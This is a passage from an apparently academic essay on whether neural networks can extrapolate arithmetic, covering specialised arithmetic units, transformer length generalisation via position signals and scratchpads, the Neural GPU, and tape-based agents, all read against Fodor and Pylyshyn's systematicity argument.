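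They traced the NALU's trouble to several causes. Both halves improve early in training, but then the gate settles on one of them more or less at random. If it settles on the wrong half, the right one receives no error signal and stops learning. Division is unstable because a negative weight on an input near 0 makes the output very large. For example, 0.001 to the power −1 is 1,000. And because the starting weights are evenly balanced between positive and negative, the first corrections to *M̂* average zero.

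Madsen and Johansen's own units are simpler. The NAU limits each weight to the range from −1 to 1 and adds a penalty that grows with the weight's distance from the nearest of −1, 0 and 1. The NMU multiplies together a factor of *Wx* + 1 − *W* for each input *x*. This factor is *x* when *W* is 1 and 1 when *W* is 0, so an input with a weight of 0 doesn't affect the product. Madsen and Johansen gave up division and the gate, so a person has to decide in advance whether a network adds or multiplies.

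None of the units, not even the NMU, learned to multiply when the training inputs lay between 1.1 and 1.2. In a task with pictures of digits, Madsen and Johansen found that the network reading the pictures could output 81 for a 9 while the NMU cancelled the error with a weight of 0.1, since 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 = 9. They had to add another penalty to prevent this.

Curry (2025), in *The Domain Mixed Unit*, reports success in all 900 runs across the four operations and nine ranges of numbers. But this benchmark has only two inputs, and Curry fixes their weights at 1 and 1 for adding and multiplying, or 1 and −1 for subtracting and dividing. Training only has to find the two numbers in the gate, which decide whether the unit works with the inputs or with their logarithms. When Curry trained the input weights too, the success rate fell sharply. Building a single unit that reliably learns all four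 operations was still an open problem.

By late 2026, much of the work on exact arithmetic had returned to representing numbers as digits. *Sketchpad* (2026) mentions specialised arithmetic units in half a sentence of its history. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small networks on step-by-step records of written arithmetic, extracted programs from the networks, and proved those programs correct for numbers of any length.

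### Implementation or useful bias

In all these cases, a network extrapolates an operation when a designer has built that operation, or one of the same form, into its units. Classicists can say that such a network implements a classical system. Marcus had already argued that a unit holding a whole quantity is a variable, and a trained NAU with weights of 1 and −1 computes *a* − *b* for any values of the variables. The pair of activations has constituents, since one unit holds *a* and the other holds *b*, but the individual quantities have none, because no part of an activation of 478 corresponds to the digit 4.

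A connectionist can call the same design a useful bias, as Trask and colleagues do. The network must still learn which of 100 inputs matter. Error correction can also pass through the unit to train another network to read words or pictures, and a calculator does not allow this. Xu and colleagues place arithmetic units in a wider class of designs that build in the nonlinear steps of a task and leave only nearly linear steps to learn. They acknowledge that this often requires expert knowledge or a long search.

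I doubt the experiments favour either description. They do show that the bias has to be quite specific. The NALU contained the right operations, but it usually failed to learn which one to use.

These networks also have limited numerical precision. In the 32-bit format that networks often use, an activation can represent every whole number exactly only up to 16,777,216. The next number, 16,777,217, is rounded. Someone writing on paper can add a digit instead, so this limit is a version of Fodor and Pylyshyn's point about memory.

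### Exactness as a criterion

Rocha and colleagues turn the pattern into a general claim. They argue that a system generalises outside its training data only if its representation is structurally equivalent to whatever produced the data. Structural equivalence means that the representation's parts and operations correspond to those of the real process for every permissible input, not just for inputs in the region where it was fitted. A formula for *x*² meets this condition, apart from rounding, but a series of straight line segments doesn't, however closely it fits.

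The condition applies to the finished system, so it doesn't limit how approximate training can be. One of their examples is a program-learning system that searches by making small weight changes, then extracts a rule and discards the network. It learned from the integers 0 to 6, and its rule worked on integers of any size. A system can also contain fitted parts, which by their account limit a result only if they help compute it.

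Under this criterion, a NALU never adds exactly, because tanh and σ approach 1 without reaching it, while a NAU can have a weight of exactly 1. But when the inputs are whole numbers, rounding can correct a small error. With weights of 0.99999, rounding to the nearest whole number gives the right sum up to about 50,000, even if training stopped at 100. The claim that only exact representations extrapolate is therefore too strong if taken literally. It is more plausible for unlimited extrapolation, where any error in the weights eventually produces wrong sums.

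Rocha and colleagues anticipate the objection that a continuous system might score highly on a particular test. They say this wouldn't refute their criterion, which concerns what a system computes. A continuous system would have to agree exactly, without getting worse, on a shift in the data chosen to defeat it. They would probably regard a system that passed this demanding test as exact.

Errors grow without bound only in networks with unbounded outputs and no rescaling of activations between layers. Other networks often drift towards a constant close to the average training answer, which is also wrong but harder to notice. An exact system also fails if its search settles on the wrong rule or if it lacks a fact it needs. Programs that search for formulas still miss many known equations.

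Their last claim is that every known repair works because a person supplied the right structure in advance. This describes the arithmetic units well. It describes the networks of Papazov and colleagues less well, because their designers put the procedure mainly into the training examples, and the networks had to learn on their own what to remember between steps.

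## Transformers trained on short sums and tested on longer ones

When a network reads numbers digit by digit, testing it on larger numbers usually also tests it on longer inputs. *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* (2019), by Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, included such tests in a benchmark of school mathematics questions. Their program generated the questions as plain text, based on a national curriculum for pupils up to the age of 16.

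### The DeepMind dataset

The questions come in dozens of types, such as adding two numbers, solving an equation, differentiating a polynomial and sorting a list. A network reads each question and writes its answer one character at a time, and the answer counts as correct only if every character is right. The program generated two million training questions of each type.

The benchmark has two sets of tests, which are scored separately. The interpolation tests contain new questions of the same types and difficulty as the training questions, and the generator limits repeats from the training set to about 2%. The extrapolation tests go beyond the training questions, with larger numbers, more numbers to add or sort, longer expressions, or more letters drawn from a bag in probability questions.

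The transformer scored 76% on interpolation and 50% on extrapolation. No recurrent network scored above 58% on interpolation or 43% on extrapolation. Only some question types have an extrapolation test (calculus, for instance, has none), so the fall from 76% to 50% doesn't measure a loss on the same kinds of question.

The results differed by problem type. The networks did well at adding two numbers larger than any in training, but failed completely at adding more than ten numbers, the most they had seen in training. So "extrapolation" in addition covers at least two abilities, and these networks had only the first, to some extent.

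Transformers also failed on some sums inside the training range. Saxton and colleagues tested sums of the form 1 + 1 + … + 1. Both a transformer and a recurrent network were right up to six ones, answered 6 for seven ones, and gave other wrong answers after that. Yet the same networks could add seven terms in sums such as −34 + 53 − 936 − 297 + 162 − 242 − 128. Saxton and colleagues had no good explanation. One guess was that the networks add the terms in groups and use the differences between terms to keep the groups apart, which wouldn't work if all the terms were the same.

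Anyone who can add those seven numbers can also add seven ones. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought no mind has irregular gaps like this among short cases, so this gap is better evidence for their view than a failure on long sums would be.

The transformer got at least 90% on questions that only added and subtracted, and on questions that only multiplied and divided. It got about 50% on questions that mixed the four operations and used brackets, although the answers were of similar size. A network can add a list of numbers in any order, but it has to work out what is inside brackets first. One transformer answered 68 to "Calculate 17 * 4." and 69 when the full stop was missing. Saxton and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned fairly shallow tricks for many of the question types.

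### Why a longer sum is a different problem

Length itself can cause trouble. A transformer trained only on sums of two three-digit numbers uses at most twelve positions in training, because a question such as "478 + 356 =" takes eight tokens and the answer at most four. A sum of two four-digit numbers can take fifteen. If the model learns a separate signal for each position, the signals for positions 13 to 15 remain untrained, like the weights from the last digit in Marcus's copying test.

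A designer can easily fix the problem of untrained position signals by starting each training sum at a random position, so that all the signals get some training. But the network must also find the digits with the same place value. In 478 + 356 the two units digits are four tokens apart. In 4786 + 3561 they are five apart, and the token four places after the first units digit is the 6 in the tens place of 3561. A network that had learned to combine tokens four apart would therefore add units to tens. In general, the distance is one more than the length of the second number, so the network has to work it out for each length.

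McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, suggested that finding the matching digits is harder for a transformer than adding them. A small experiment supports this. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained a tiny transformer on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, written with leading zeros, as in 49+07=056. These sums contain all 200 column cases. The network got 92% of the sums right. When Shintani added one more leading zero to each number in the same sums, as in 049+007=0056, accuracy fell to 0.08%.

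Some transformers cannot add reliably without position information. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) proved in *Position Coupling* that a one-layer transformer without it must begin its answer the same way for any two questions that contain the same tokens in a different order, as long as the last token is the same. It would have to start its answers to 478 + 356 (834) and 874 + 635 (1,509) with the same digit. They calculated that such a network could get at most 6.2% of three-digit sums and 0.13% of five-digit sums right.

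### Four repairs

The simplest repair is to write the answer backwards, as the networks in *From Interpolation to Extrapolation* did, so that 653 + 49 = 702 becomes 653 + 49 = 207. The network then never has to store a carry, because it can recover it from the digits it has already written. In the tens column, for example, 5 + 4 is 9 but the network has written 0, so a 1 must have come in from the units. The total was therefore 10, and a 1 goes on to the hundreds. In general, if a column contains the digits *a* and *b* and the written digit is *d*, the incoming carry is (*d* − *a* − *b*) mod 10. Each new digit depends on only five others, two in its own column and three in the column before.

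The network still has to find those five digits. Cho and colleagues reversed the answers and added leading zeros to give both numbers the same length. They found that networks with no position signals, or with ordinary ones started at random positions, did not extend well to longer sums.

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), by Hattie Zhou and colleagues, uses index hints, which are letters placed before each digit to mark its place, so that 653 + 49 = 702 becomes a0b6c5d3 + a0b0c4d9 = a0b7c0d2. The network can then match up digits that have the same letter. The hints make every sum about twice as long, and the network has to write the letters in its answer too. The method is also unreliable. McLeish and colleagues describe later work in which the accuracy of networks trained with hints varied with their random starts, from nearly perfect on 100-digit sums to 0% on 90-digit sums.

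McLeish and colleagues moved the labels into the position signals. They wrote every number backwards and gave each digit a signal for its place within its own number, which they called an Abacus embedding. For example, 478 + 356 becomes 874 + 653, where the 8 and the 6 get signal 1, the 7 and the 5 get signal 2, and the 4 and the 3 get signal 3. The answer's digits get signals in the same order. In training, the count started from a random number between 1 and 100, so that short sums also trained the signals that longer sums need. The network still can't go past the highest signal it has trained, so the designer fixes the longest possible sum in advance.

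Cho and colleagues independently had the same idea and called it position coupling. They too gave digits of equal place value the same signal, but they kept the two numbers in the usual order and reversed only the answer.

A second paper by Cho, Cha and colleagues, *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024), addressed sums with many terms, on which the DeepMind networks had failed completely. Its transformer received two signals with each digit, one for the digit's place in its number and one for which number in the list it belonged to. The transformer also wrote out a running total after each number.

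| Repair | Trained on | Whole answers correct on longer sums |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed answers and index hints | 1 to 30 digits | Above 95% up to 50 digits at most; complete failure from 70 |
| Abacus embeddings | up to 20 digits | Up to 99% at 100 digits |
| Position coupling | 1 to 10 digits | Above 95% up to 70 digits |
| Position coupling | 1 to 20 digits | Above 95% up to 135 digits |
| Position coupling | 1 to 30 digits | Above 95% up to 200 digits, the longest tested |
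| Two-level coupling with running totals | 2 to 10 numbers of up to 10 digits | At least 90% up to 30 numbers of 30 digits |

These scores require high accuracy on each digit. If errors were independent, a network could make only about one mistake per 4,000 digits and still get 95% of 200-digit sums right.

Still, the length a network can reach depends on the lengths it trained on. With training sums of up to 160 digits, position coupling reached 500 digits, so its reach fell from about seven times the training length to about three. A person who has learned the column method from three-digit sums can add 500-digit numbers without seeing longer examples. The networks seem to learn something close to the rule, with errors that grow as sums get further from the training data, just as a unit with a weight of 0.99999 instead of 1 adds well until the numbers get large enough.

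Transformers can in principle add much longer numbers than the trained networks did. Cho and colleagues showed how to set the weights of a one-layer transformer with coupled positions so that it adds numbers of up to 2^⌊(*d*−17)/2⌋ − 2 digits, where *d* is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. With *d* = 57, that is more than a million digits. Each digit in a transformer keeps its own list, so the network only has to tell the places apart, whereas the network in Smolensky's scheme had to extract every digit from one shared pattern, which meant that the number of places could grow only as fast as the number of units. Training didn't find weights this good, although the trained networks attended to the same digits as the hand-built one. Networks with six layers did slightly worse than those with one to five, and Cho and colleagues suspect that larger networks more easily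 find shortcuts that work only at the training lengths.

### Tasks with a short program

These repairs work for addition because researchers designed them around what addition requires. Hattie Zhou and colleagues wanted to predict which tasks a transformer will extend to longer inputs. They used RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations resemble what a transformer's layers can do. A RASP-L program takes a sequence of any length and returns one of the same length. It can't contain loops or branches, and it can do very little arithmetic on positions. Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer trained on short inputs will probably extend a task to longer ones if a short RASP-L program performs the task at every length.

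According to *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), results on several tasks fit the conjecture. Transformers generalize to longer inputs on counting, sorting, finding the most common item, and copying a sequence in which no item repeats, all of which have a RASP-L program. They generalize badly on copying a sequence with repeats, finding whether a string has an odd number of 1s, and ordinary addition, which have no known RASP-L program.

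Addition is hard for a RASP-L program for two reasons. To match a digit with the one in the same place in the other number, the program has to calculate one position from another and from the length of the number, which RASP-L doesn't allow. And if the answer starts with the first digit, the program has to follow the carries through the whole sum before it can write anything. Index hints remove the first difficulty, because the program can look for a matching letter, and reversed answers remove the second. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* reports the first strong generalization to longer sums by transformers trained from scratch, using changes of this kind.

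The conjecture explains why such different repairs work, because each changes the task into one with a short program. But a program may exist even if no one knows of it, and the conjecture is about what training is likely to find, not what a transformer can represent. The hand-built network of Cho and colleagues adds million-digit numbers without loops, but only because its position signals already supply the results of operations that the language forbids.

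Another option is to apply the same layers repeatedly, in a loop. A binary sum shows why this might help. To add 1011 and 0110, first add each column and ignore the carries, which gives 1101. Only one column had two 1s, so the carries, moved one place to the left, are 0100. Then add 1101 and 0100 in the same way, and repeat until there are no carries left. The results are 1001 with carries 1000, then 0001 with carries 10000, and finally 10001. Each round is the same simple operation on every column, but longer numbers can need more rounds. A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, while a looped transformer can repeat its layers more times for longer sums. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* found that looping generalized to longer inputs better than the alternatives it tested.

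Looped transformers can learn to add numbers longer than those they were trained on, but they don't do so reliably. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers on binary sums of fewer than 20 digits and tested them on sums of 20 to 60 digits. All runs did well on short sums, but some stayed accurate far beyond the training lengths while others collapsed soon after 20 digits. When the number of loops matched the number of digits, accuracy on long sums had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points across runs, compared with less than 1 point for transformers without loops, which reliably failed. Varying the number of loops at random during training made the results more consistent, but sometimes they were consistently poor.

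This variation matters for the 1988 argument because a kind of network that becomes systematic only in some runs doesn't explain systematicity. Looped transformers and index hints therefore explain it poorly. Abacus embeddings do better, since McLeish and colleagues averaged over three runs and report fairly consistent results.

### Learning from its own answers

All the repairs so far change the network or the way the sums are written. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Nayoung Lee and colleagues (2025) kept the architecture and position signals the same and changed where the training examples come from. They first trained a transformer on short sums with correct answers. The network then answered slightly longer sums, which they added to the training set with the network's own answers. After more training, they repeated the process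 with longer sums. A network that started with numbers of up to 10 digits learned to add 100-digit numbers this way, with no sign of levelling off.

A network trained on ten-digit sums may do well on eleven digits and badly on twenty, so each round of the method requires it to handle only slightly longer sums. Mistakes can build up, because a network that trains on wrong answers gives more wrong answers in the next round. In some tasks Lee and colleagues therefore filtered the answers, for example by keeping only those on which several separately trained networks agreed.

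Whether this counts as extrapolation depends on what one includes in the training data. Nobody gives the network the correct answer to a 50-digit sum, so its knowledge of how to add 50-digit numbers must come from the short sums. But by the time it adds 50-digit numbers well, it has practised on many sums of nearly that length, and a child doesn't have to practise every length in turn. Lee and colleagues have found a way for a standard transformer to learn to add long numbers, but Fodor and Pylyshyn's notion of productivity requires this ability to come with the ability to add short ones, and in the transformer it does not.

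### Standard and looped networks in 2026

Without these methods, transformers trained from scratch still fail on sums slightly longer than those they were trained on. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* tested whether training on more tasks would help, using small transformers trained on between one and sixteen tasks with whole numbers of one to five digits. With eight tasks, the networks got 86% of sums right at the training lengths. On numbers of seven to ten digits, the networks scored zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication in every mixture of tasks that included those operations.

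They also scored zero at adding 1. Adding 1 to a ten-digit number usually changes only the last digit, so carrying can hardly explain the failure. One possible cause is the format, since every question began with the number of digits, and few if any training questions would have begun with 7 or more.

Carrying more information from one token to the next doesn't necessarily help a transformer add longer numbers. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, split a transformer's layers into two groups and fed the final state of the second group back in at the next token. They trained five versions of this design and a standard transformer on sums of one- to eight-digit numbers with reversed digits. All six were perfect at those lengths. At nine digits, the best of the five got 68% of tokens right and the standard transformer got 59%. At 32 digits, all six got between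 15% and 17%, with the standard transformer at 17%.

Even these scores overstate how well the networks add. Zhang and colleagues gave the networks the correct earlier tokens at every step, so one mistake could not cause others, and they counted punctuation and the end marker as well as digits. Guessing digits at random would get 10% of them right. If errors were independent, a network that gets 68% of tokens right would get a whole ten-token answer right about 2% of the time.

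The same design did far better at deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s. After training on strings of at most 40 bits, two versions made no errors on 256-bit strings, while the standard transformer did no better than chance. Both this task and addition require a network to carry one bit of information along a sequence. In the first task, the bits arrive one after another. The design probably did worse at addition because the network must also find two digits in different places for every column, and a better memory for the carry doesn't help if it can't find them.

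In Shintani's experiment, the layout problem shrank only when the training set included the same small sums in the wider layout, which raised accuracy on that layout from almost nothing to 44%. Simplified versions of position coupling and similar methods did not help by themselves. These results don't contradict those of Cho and colleagues, who trained much larger networks on sums of many lengths, while Shintani's network was trained on numbers of only one length.

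The network still got almost every real three-digit sum wrong. When two numbers below 100 are added, the hundreds digit of the answer is 1 if the tens column carries and 0 if it doesn't. So the rule "write the carry in the hundreds place" fits every training sum as well as the correct rule, just as Kripke's quus fits every sum of numbers below 57. For 289 + 173, the false rule gives 1 in the hundreds place instead of 4. The network strongly favoured the false rule's digit.

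Shintani added examples aimed at this error, and the network came to favour the correct digit. The same amount of extra practice on old examples changed nothing. But accuracy on three-digit sums rose only to between 2.5% and 4.5%. The network now often got the first two digits of the answer right, but in those cases it got the last two right less than a tenth of the time. Examples that taught the lower digits together with the correct upper ones raised accuracy to between 54% and 70%, and to more than 70% in a larger network. When the larger network got the upper digits right, nearly all its remaining errors were in the tens digit alone. That digit was too low when the tens column didn't carry and too high when it did. A last set of examples raised accuracy on the hardest sums from 66% to 82%.

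So a network can be trained on all 200 column cases and still not learn the column method. Each time Shintani removed one cause of failure, another appeared, and a person had to diagnose it and choose the examples. The networks were tiny, and they wrote their answers from left to right, which makes carrying harder. Larger networks with reversed answers may not go through the same stages. But the experiment shows why a single score for "longer sums" is little help in identifying what a network has failed to learn.

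### Who lined up the columns

The most effective fixes mark which digits belong together. Cho and colleagues describe their method as injecting a task's known structure into a transformer. From the classical side, this looks like Marcus's point about shared weights again, because the designers understood place value and built it into the network. A new task can also need new signals. Adding many numbers took two levels of position coupling, and multiplying two long numbers took three. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks whose structure they already knew, and they leave it to future work to have a network discover such structure itself.

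The reply is that people get the same help. McLeish and colleagues compare their embeddings to the way people begin long addition by lining up digits of equal place value in columns. Children learn this from teachers, and few would invent it. The embeddings also don't indicate which digit to write or when to carry, so the network still has to learn both. McLeish and colleagues also used them for subtraction, multiplication and sorting, and a single network learned to add and subtract numbers much longer than those it was trained on.

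The comparison with teaching is only partly right, however. A child who has learned to line up columns does it herself, wherever the numbers are written on the page. With Abacus embeddings or position coupling, a separate program works out the place of every digit in each new sum before the network receives it. This is more like giving the child squared paper with the digits already in the right boxes. The network learns to add digits that have already been lined up, which is part of the column method but not all of it.

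Aligning the digits is not always enough, either. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) tested signals like the Abacus embeddings on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The model got 92% of sums right at the training lengths, which went up to 20 digits, 73% with one or two more digits, and 34% with three or four more. The paper points out that the signals mark the columns but give no procedure for carrying. The result counts against the simplest claims on both sides. If the designers had supplied the whole rule, the model should not have failed so often within four extra digits. A child taught only to line up the columns would not have failed that way either.

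## Networks with room to write: recurrent networks, scratchpads and tapes

Someone who adds two long numbers on paper doesn't need to remember them, because she looks at one column at a time and the rest stays on the page. Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed that a network can't gain memory without gaining connections and so becoming a different network, but a network that could write could store more without new connections. Connectionists had suggested a similar idea two years earlier.

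### Long multiplication, one glance at a time

The suggestion comes from Rumelhart, McClelland, Smolensky and Hinton, in *Schemata and Sequential Thought* (1986). They asked how people can do mathematics at all if the mind works mainly by recognising patterns. Their example is 343 × 822. Hardly anyone can see the answer at a glance, the way a chess expert can see the right move. But people can learn to write one number below the other and to see that a 6 belongs under the 3 and the 2. Writing the 6 changes the page, and they can then see what to do next. This reduces the problem to nine single-digit multiplications and a few additions, all easy to recognise.

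Rumelhart and colleagues call this "real symbol processing" and suspect that it is the main kind people are capable of. On their view, mental arithmetic comes later, when people who have practised on paper can solve simple enough problems by imagining the paper and working on that. They also think that new ways of writing problems down are hard to invent, so most people learn theirs from their culture, often at school. They admit that these ideas are highly speculative and not tied to any particular network.

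Both sides can explain why people add better with pencil and paper. In Fodor and Pylyshyn's account, people already know how to add numbers of any length, and the paper only reduces the load on their memory. In the 1986 account, the paper is part of the ability, because without real or imagined paper they can only recognise small patterns.

### A network that moves along the columns

Cottrell and Tsung (1989), in *Learning Simple Arithmetic Procedures*, turned the proposal into a working network for addition. The network received the two digits of one column and, at each step, output one of four actions: write a digit, signal a carry, move to the next column, or stop. To make the task harder, Cottrell and Tsung left the carry off the page, so the network had to store it internally. It could do so because it was a simple recurrent network of the kind Elman designed, in which the hidden units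 (16 here) receive a copy of their own activations from the previous step.

They used base 4, which has 16 pairs of digits to learn instead of the 100 in base 10. In base 4, 23 is eleven and 12 is six. To add them, the network should write 1, carry, move on, write 0, carry, move on, write 1 and stop. The result, 101, is seventeen.

There are 4,096 sums of numbers with up to three base-4 digits. Training on a random 1% of them gave poor results on the rest, and a network trained on 8% from the start got stuck with a large error. Starting with 1% and doubling the set whenever the network had roughly learned the current one worked better. Once the network had learned 8%, or about 330 sums, it did very well on the others.

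Cottrell and Tsung then tested the network on 100 sums of longer numbers, and it got 10% wrong. After a little training on some of these, it got fewer than 1% of further sums wrong and could still add three-digit numbers. They concluded that it had learned the procedure and needed only small refinements, though someone who knows the procedure shouldn't need any. The errors plausibly came from the network's record of earlier steps, which is the only new thing in a long sum because the columns look the same as in a short one. Cottrell and Tsung found that the hidden units kept track of how far along the sum was. This information is useless for adding, and its values in a long sum would be unfamiliar to the network.

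The hidden units also stored the carry. On a plot of their activity, the steps at which the network moved on after a carry all fell on the opposite side from those at which it moved on without one. So the network had learned roughly the machine with two internal states that can add numbers of any length, along with some information it didn't need.

A second experiment, in which the network had to move to the next column before announcing the carry, showed that the kind of memory matters. A network whose only memory was a running average of its own outputs couldn't learn this task. After it wrote a 1, its memory did not distinguish a column of 0 and 1, which gives no carry, from a column of 2 and 3, which does (2 + 3 is 11 in base 4). The network that copied its hidden units did learn the task, though it took about twice as long.

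### The Neural GPU

Carrying in addition takes one bit of memory, but multiplication takes more memory as the numbers get longer. *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (Kaiser and Sutskever, 2015) introduced a network whose memory grows with the length of the question. It stores the question on a strip of cells, one for each symbol, and updates all the cells at once. The same weights compute each cell's new contents from its current contents and those of its neighbours. The number of updates equals the length of the question, so longer questions also get more computation, but the number of weights stays at about 30,000.

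This avoids Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection to adding units. A new cell's connections are copies of the existing ones, so adding cells doesn't change the rule the network applies.

Kaiser and Sutskever trained their networks only on questions and answers, using binary numbers of up to 20 digits. The best networks made no mistakes in adding or multiplying binary numbers of 2,000 digits, about the longest the researchers could test. A standard recurrent network with attention got 73% of 25-digit sums right and none of the 100-digit ones.

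For each result, though, they trained 729 networks with different settings and random starts, and usually only a few worked at 2,000 digits. Many more worked at 40 or 200. None learned to multiply long decimal numbers.

The successful networks were also less reliable than they seemed. Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, point out that random sums rarely contain long carries. In binary, the chance that a carry travels *k* columns is about 2⁻ᵏ, so a random test will hardly ever include one that travels more than 20. Most networks failed when tested on sums with longer carries. Extra training on long carries helped only up to the length used in training, and the networks usually got carries of 20 columns right but not carries of 30.

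Price and colleagues then trained a decimal addition network from 1,121 random starts. In 94% of these runs, the network got more than half its answers wrong once a carry had to travel 7 to 9 digits. The best network managed carries of 112 digits. The researchers estimate that finding one that could carry through 1,000 digits would take about 200 million random starts.

Larger networks did learn decimal multiplication when they were trained first in base 2, then in base 4 and then in base 10. But a network that was nearly perfect at multiplying random 100-digit numbers could solve 2 × 2 and then fail when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to failures that came only from a problem's length, but they should object to this one, because the network could solve much harder problems of the same length.

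Later versions of the Neural GPU trained more reliably. Freivalds and Liepins (2017), in *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, report that every network they trained had less than 1% error on inputs 100 times longer than those in training, compared with only a few of 729 earlier networks. But long carries are rare in random sums, so a network that failed on all of them could score just as well.

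### Transformers that show their working

A transformer reads back every token it has written, so it can write down intermediate results and use them later. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained language models to write their intermediate steps in a "scratchpad". For 478 + 356, a scratchpad might have one line for each column, with the digit to write and the carry. Language models of the time struggled to add long numbers or work out what a computer program would do, and scratchpads made them much better at both. Each step the model writes gives it more passes through its layers, so it no longer has to do the whole calculation in a fixed number of layers.

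Scratchpads did not always lead to a general procedure, however. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned language models, or trained them further, on short problems. Even with scratchpads, the models did badly on longer problems because they had picked up patterns that only fit the short ones. Using larger models, up to 100 billion weights, didn't solve this. But when they instead put a few worked examples in the prompt without changing the weights, the models followed the same format on much longer problems and did far better. They concluded that models learn some skills better from examples in the prompt than from fine-tuning, even when the data for fine-tuning is unlimited.

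Both sides can cite this result. Error correction on short problems failed to produce a general rule, as Marcus would have expected. But the models that followed the worked examples were also neural networks, and they must have learned to follow a procedure in their earlier training. A classicist might answer that worked examples in a prompt are rather like a program on a tape that a general-purpose computer reads and carries out.

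Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, studied multiplication and two kinds of puzzle. They prompted and trained models, both with and without scratchpads, and found limits each time. They were concerned that a model can get part of an answer right from surface patterns. The last digit of 343 × 822, for example, depends only on 3 × 2, so a model can learn to get it right without learning to multiply. They also argued that errors accumulate as the number of steps grows. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers takes 400 single-digit multiplications. If a model gets each of these right 99% of the time and never corrects itself, it will get all of them right less than 2% of the time.

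Later reasoning models write out long working without being asked. Their developers reward them for correct final answers, so they can learn to check their steps and start again after a mistake. The failures of 2022 and 2023 are therefore a poor guide to current models. But these models still use their own output as memory. According to *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a scratchpad keeps earlier results available for later steps but doesn't check that each step follows from the one before, and long scratchpads can become difficult to use reliably.

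### An agent on squared paper

A language model can only add to the end of its scratchpad. A person with a pencil can go back to any part of the page and change it. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025), in *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, gave a small network a sheet of squared paper with no edges. The network sees one square at a time. At each step it chooses a symbol to leave in the square, and then it moves up, down, left or right, or stays where it is. Its internal state is a short list of numbers, *h*. If the square contains the symbol *x*, then:

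- the new state is *A*(*x*)*h*;
- the largest number in *B*(*x*)*h* determines the symbol it writes;
- the largest number in *C*(*x*)*h* determines the move.

*A*, *B* and *C* are tables of weights with a separate part for each symbol, and training adjusts them.

The training examples come from a program that does arithmetic on the same paper. The network learns to predict the program's next action from what the program has seen so far. Papazov and colleagues compare the network to students who can see what a teacher writes on a blackboard and where she moves the chalk, but not what she is thinking. They justify training on steps by citing E. M. Gold's 1967 proof that no method can learn every computable function from questions and answers alone.

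| Task | Training examples | Longest numbers in training | Longest numbers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 20 | 3 digits | 3,850 digits |
| Decimal addition | 225 | 3 digits | 2,450 digits |
| Binary multiplication | 750 | 5 digits | 600 digits |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 180 digits |

The best networks made no errors in any of these tests, which stopped only when the computer ran out of memory. The 225 decimal sums consisted of every pair of single digits, every pair of three-digit numbers made of one repeated digit, such as 777 + 555, and 25 others. At each test length, Papazov and colleagues used only ten random pairs, plus every pair of numbers made of one repeated digit, which had turned out to be the hard cases. The Neural GPU, trained on about 200,000 examples, failed on such pairs even when they were short.

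Adding two 2,450-digit numbers took the network about 12 million steps, although the longest addition record in its training had 70. It presumably took so many because the two numbers are written on one line, so the network has to move from one to the other and back for every digit. It used the same 8,900 weights for short and long sums, with more space to write on for the long ones.

It is less clear how much the network discovered for itself. Papazov and colleagues contrast their method with that of Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, who trained transformers on records of a Turing machine's steps. Those records included the machine's internal states, so in Papazov and colleagues' view the transformers only had to memorise an algorithm. Their own network had to infer the states from the actions. But they set the length of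 *h* to the number of states in the program (20 for decimal addition and 108 for decimal multiplication), which gave the network information that a student watching a teacher at a blackboard wouldn't have.

Tests also can't prove that a network has learned the right procedure for numbers of every length. Papazov and colleagues note that no general method can decide whether two machines of this kind always behave alike. They later avoided this problem by extracting particular programs from trained networks and proving those programs correct.

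### Three kinds of column

For addition, a network can do without the paper if it receives the numbers one column at a time and remembers the carry. Mohri (2026), in *Rational Transductors*, gave a transformer a small extra component for this purpose. The component's state is a list of numbers, and each input symbol has its own matrix that turns the old state into the new one. To track a carry, it has to learn three cases:

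- If the two digits add up to more than 9, the column generates a carry, whether or not one came in.
- If they add up to exactly 9, the column propagates the carry, so one goes out only if one came in.
- If they add up to less than 9, the column kills the carry, and none goes out.

In 2678 + 1325, the units column (8 + 5) generates a carry, the tens (7 + 2) and hundreds (6 + 3) propagate it, and the thousands (2 + 1) kill it by adding it to their sum without carrying further, which gives 4003. Of the 100 pairs of digits, 45 sum to 10 or more and generate a carry, 10 sum to 9 and propagate an incoming carry, and 45 sum to 8 or less and kill it.

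The simplest such state has two numbers, with (1, 0) for no carry and (0, 1) for a carry. The matrix for killing turns either state into (1, 0), the matrix for generating turns either into (0, 1), and the matrix for propagating leaves both unchanged. Mohri's component had four numbers in its state, and its matrices came from training.

Any two adjacent columns, taken together, also generate, propagate or kill a carry. For example, a column that generates followed by one that propagates has the same effect as a single column that generates. A computer can therefore combine neighbouring columns in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, before it knows whether a carry is coming in. It can work out the carries for 1,000 columns in about ten rounds. Combining columns never produces a fourth case, so carrying in a long sum involves the same three cases as in a short one.

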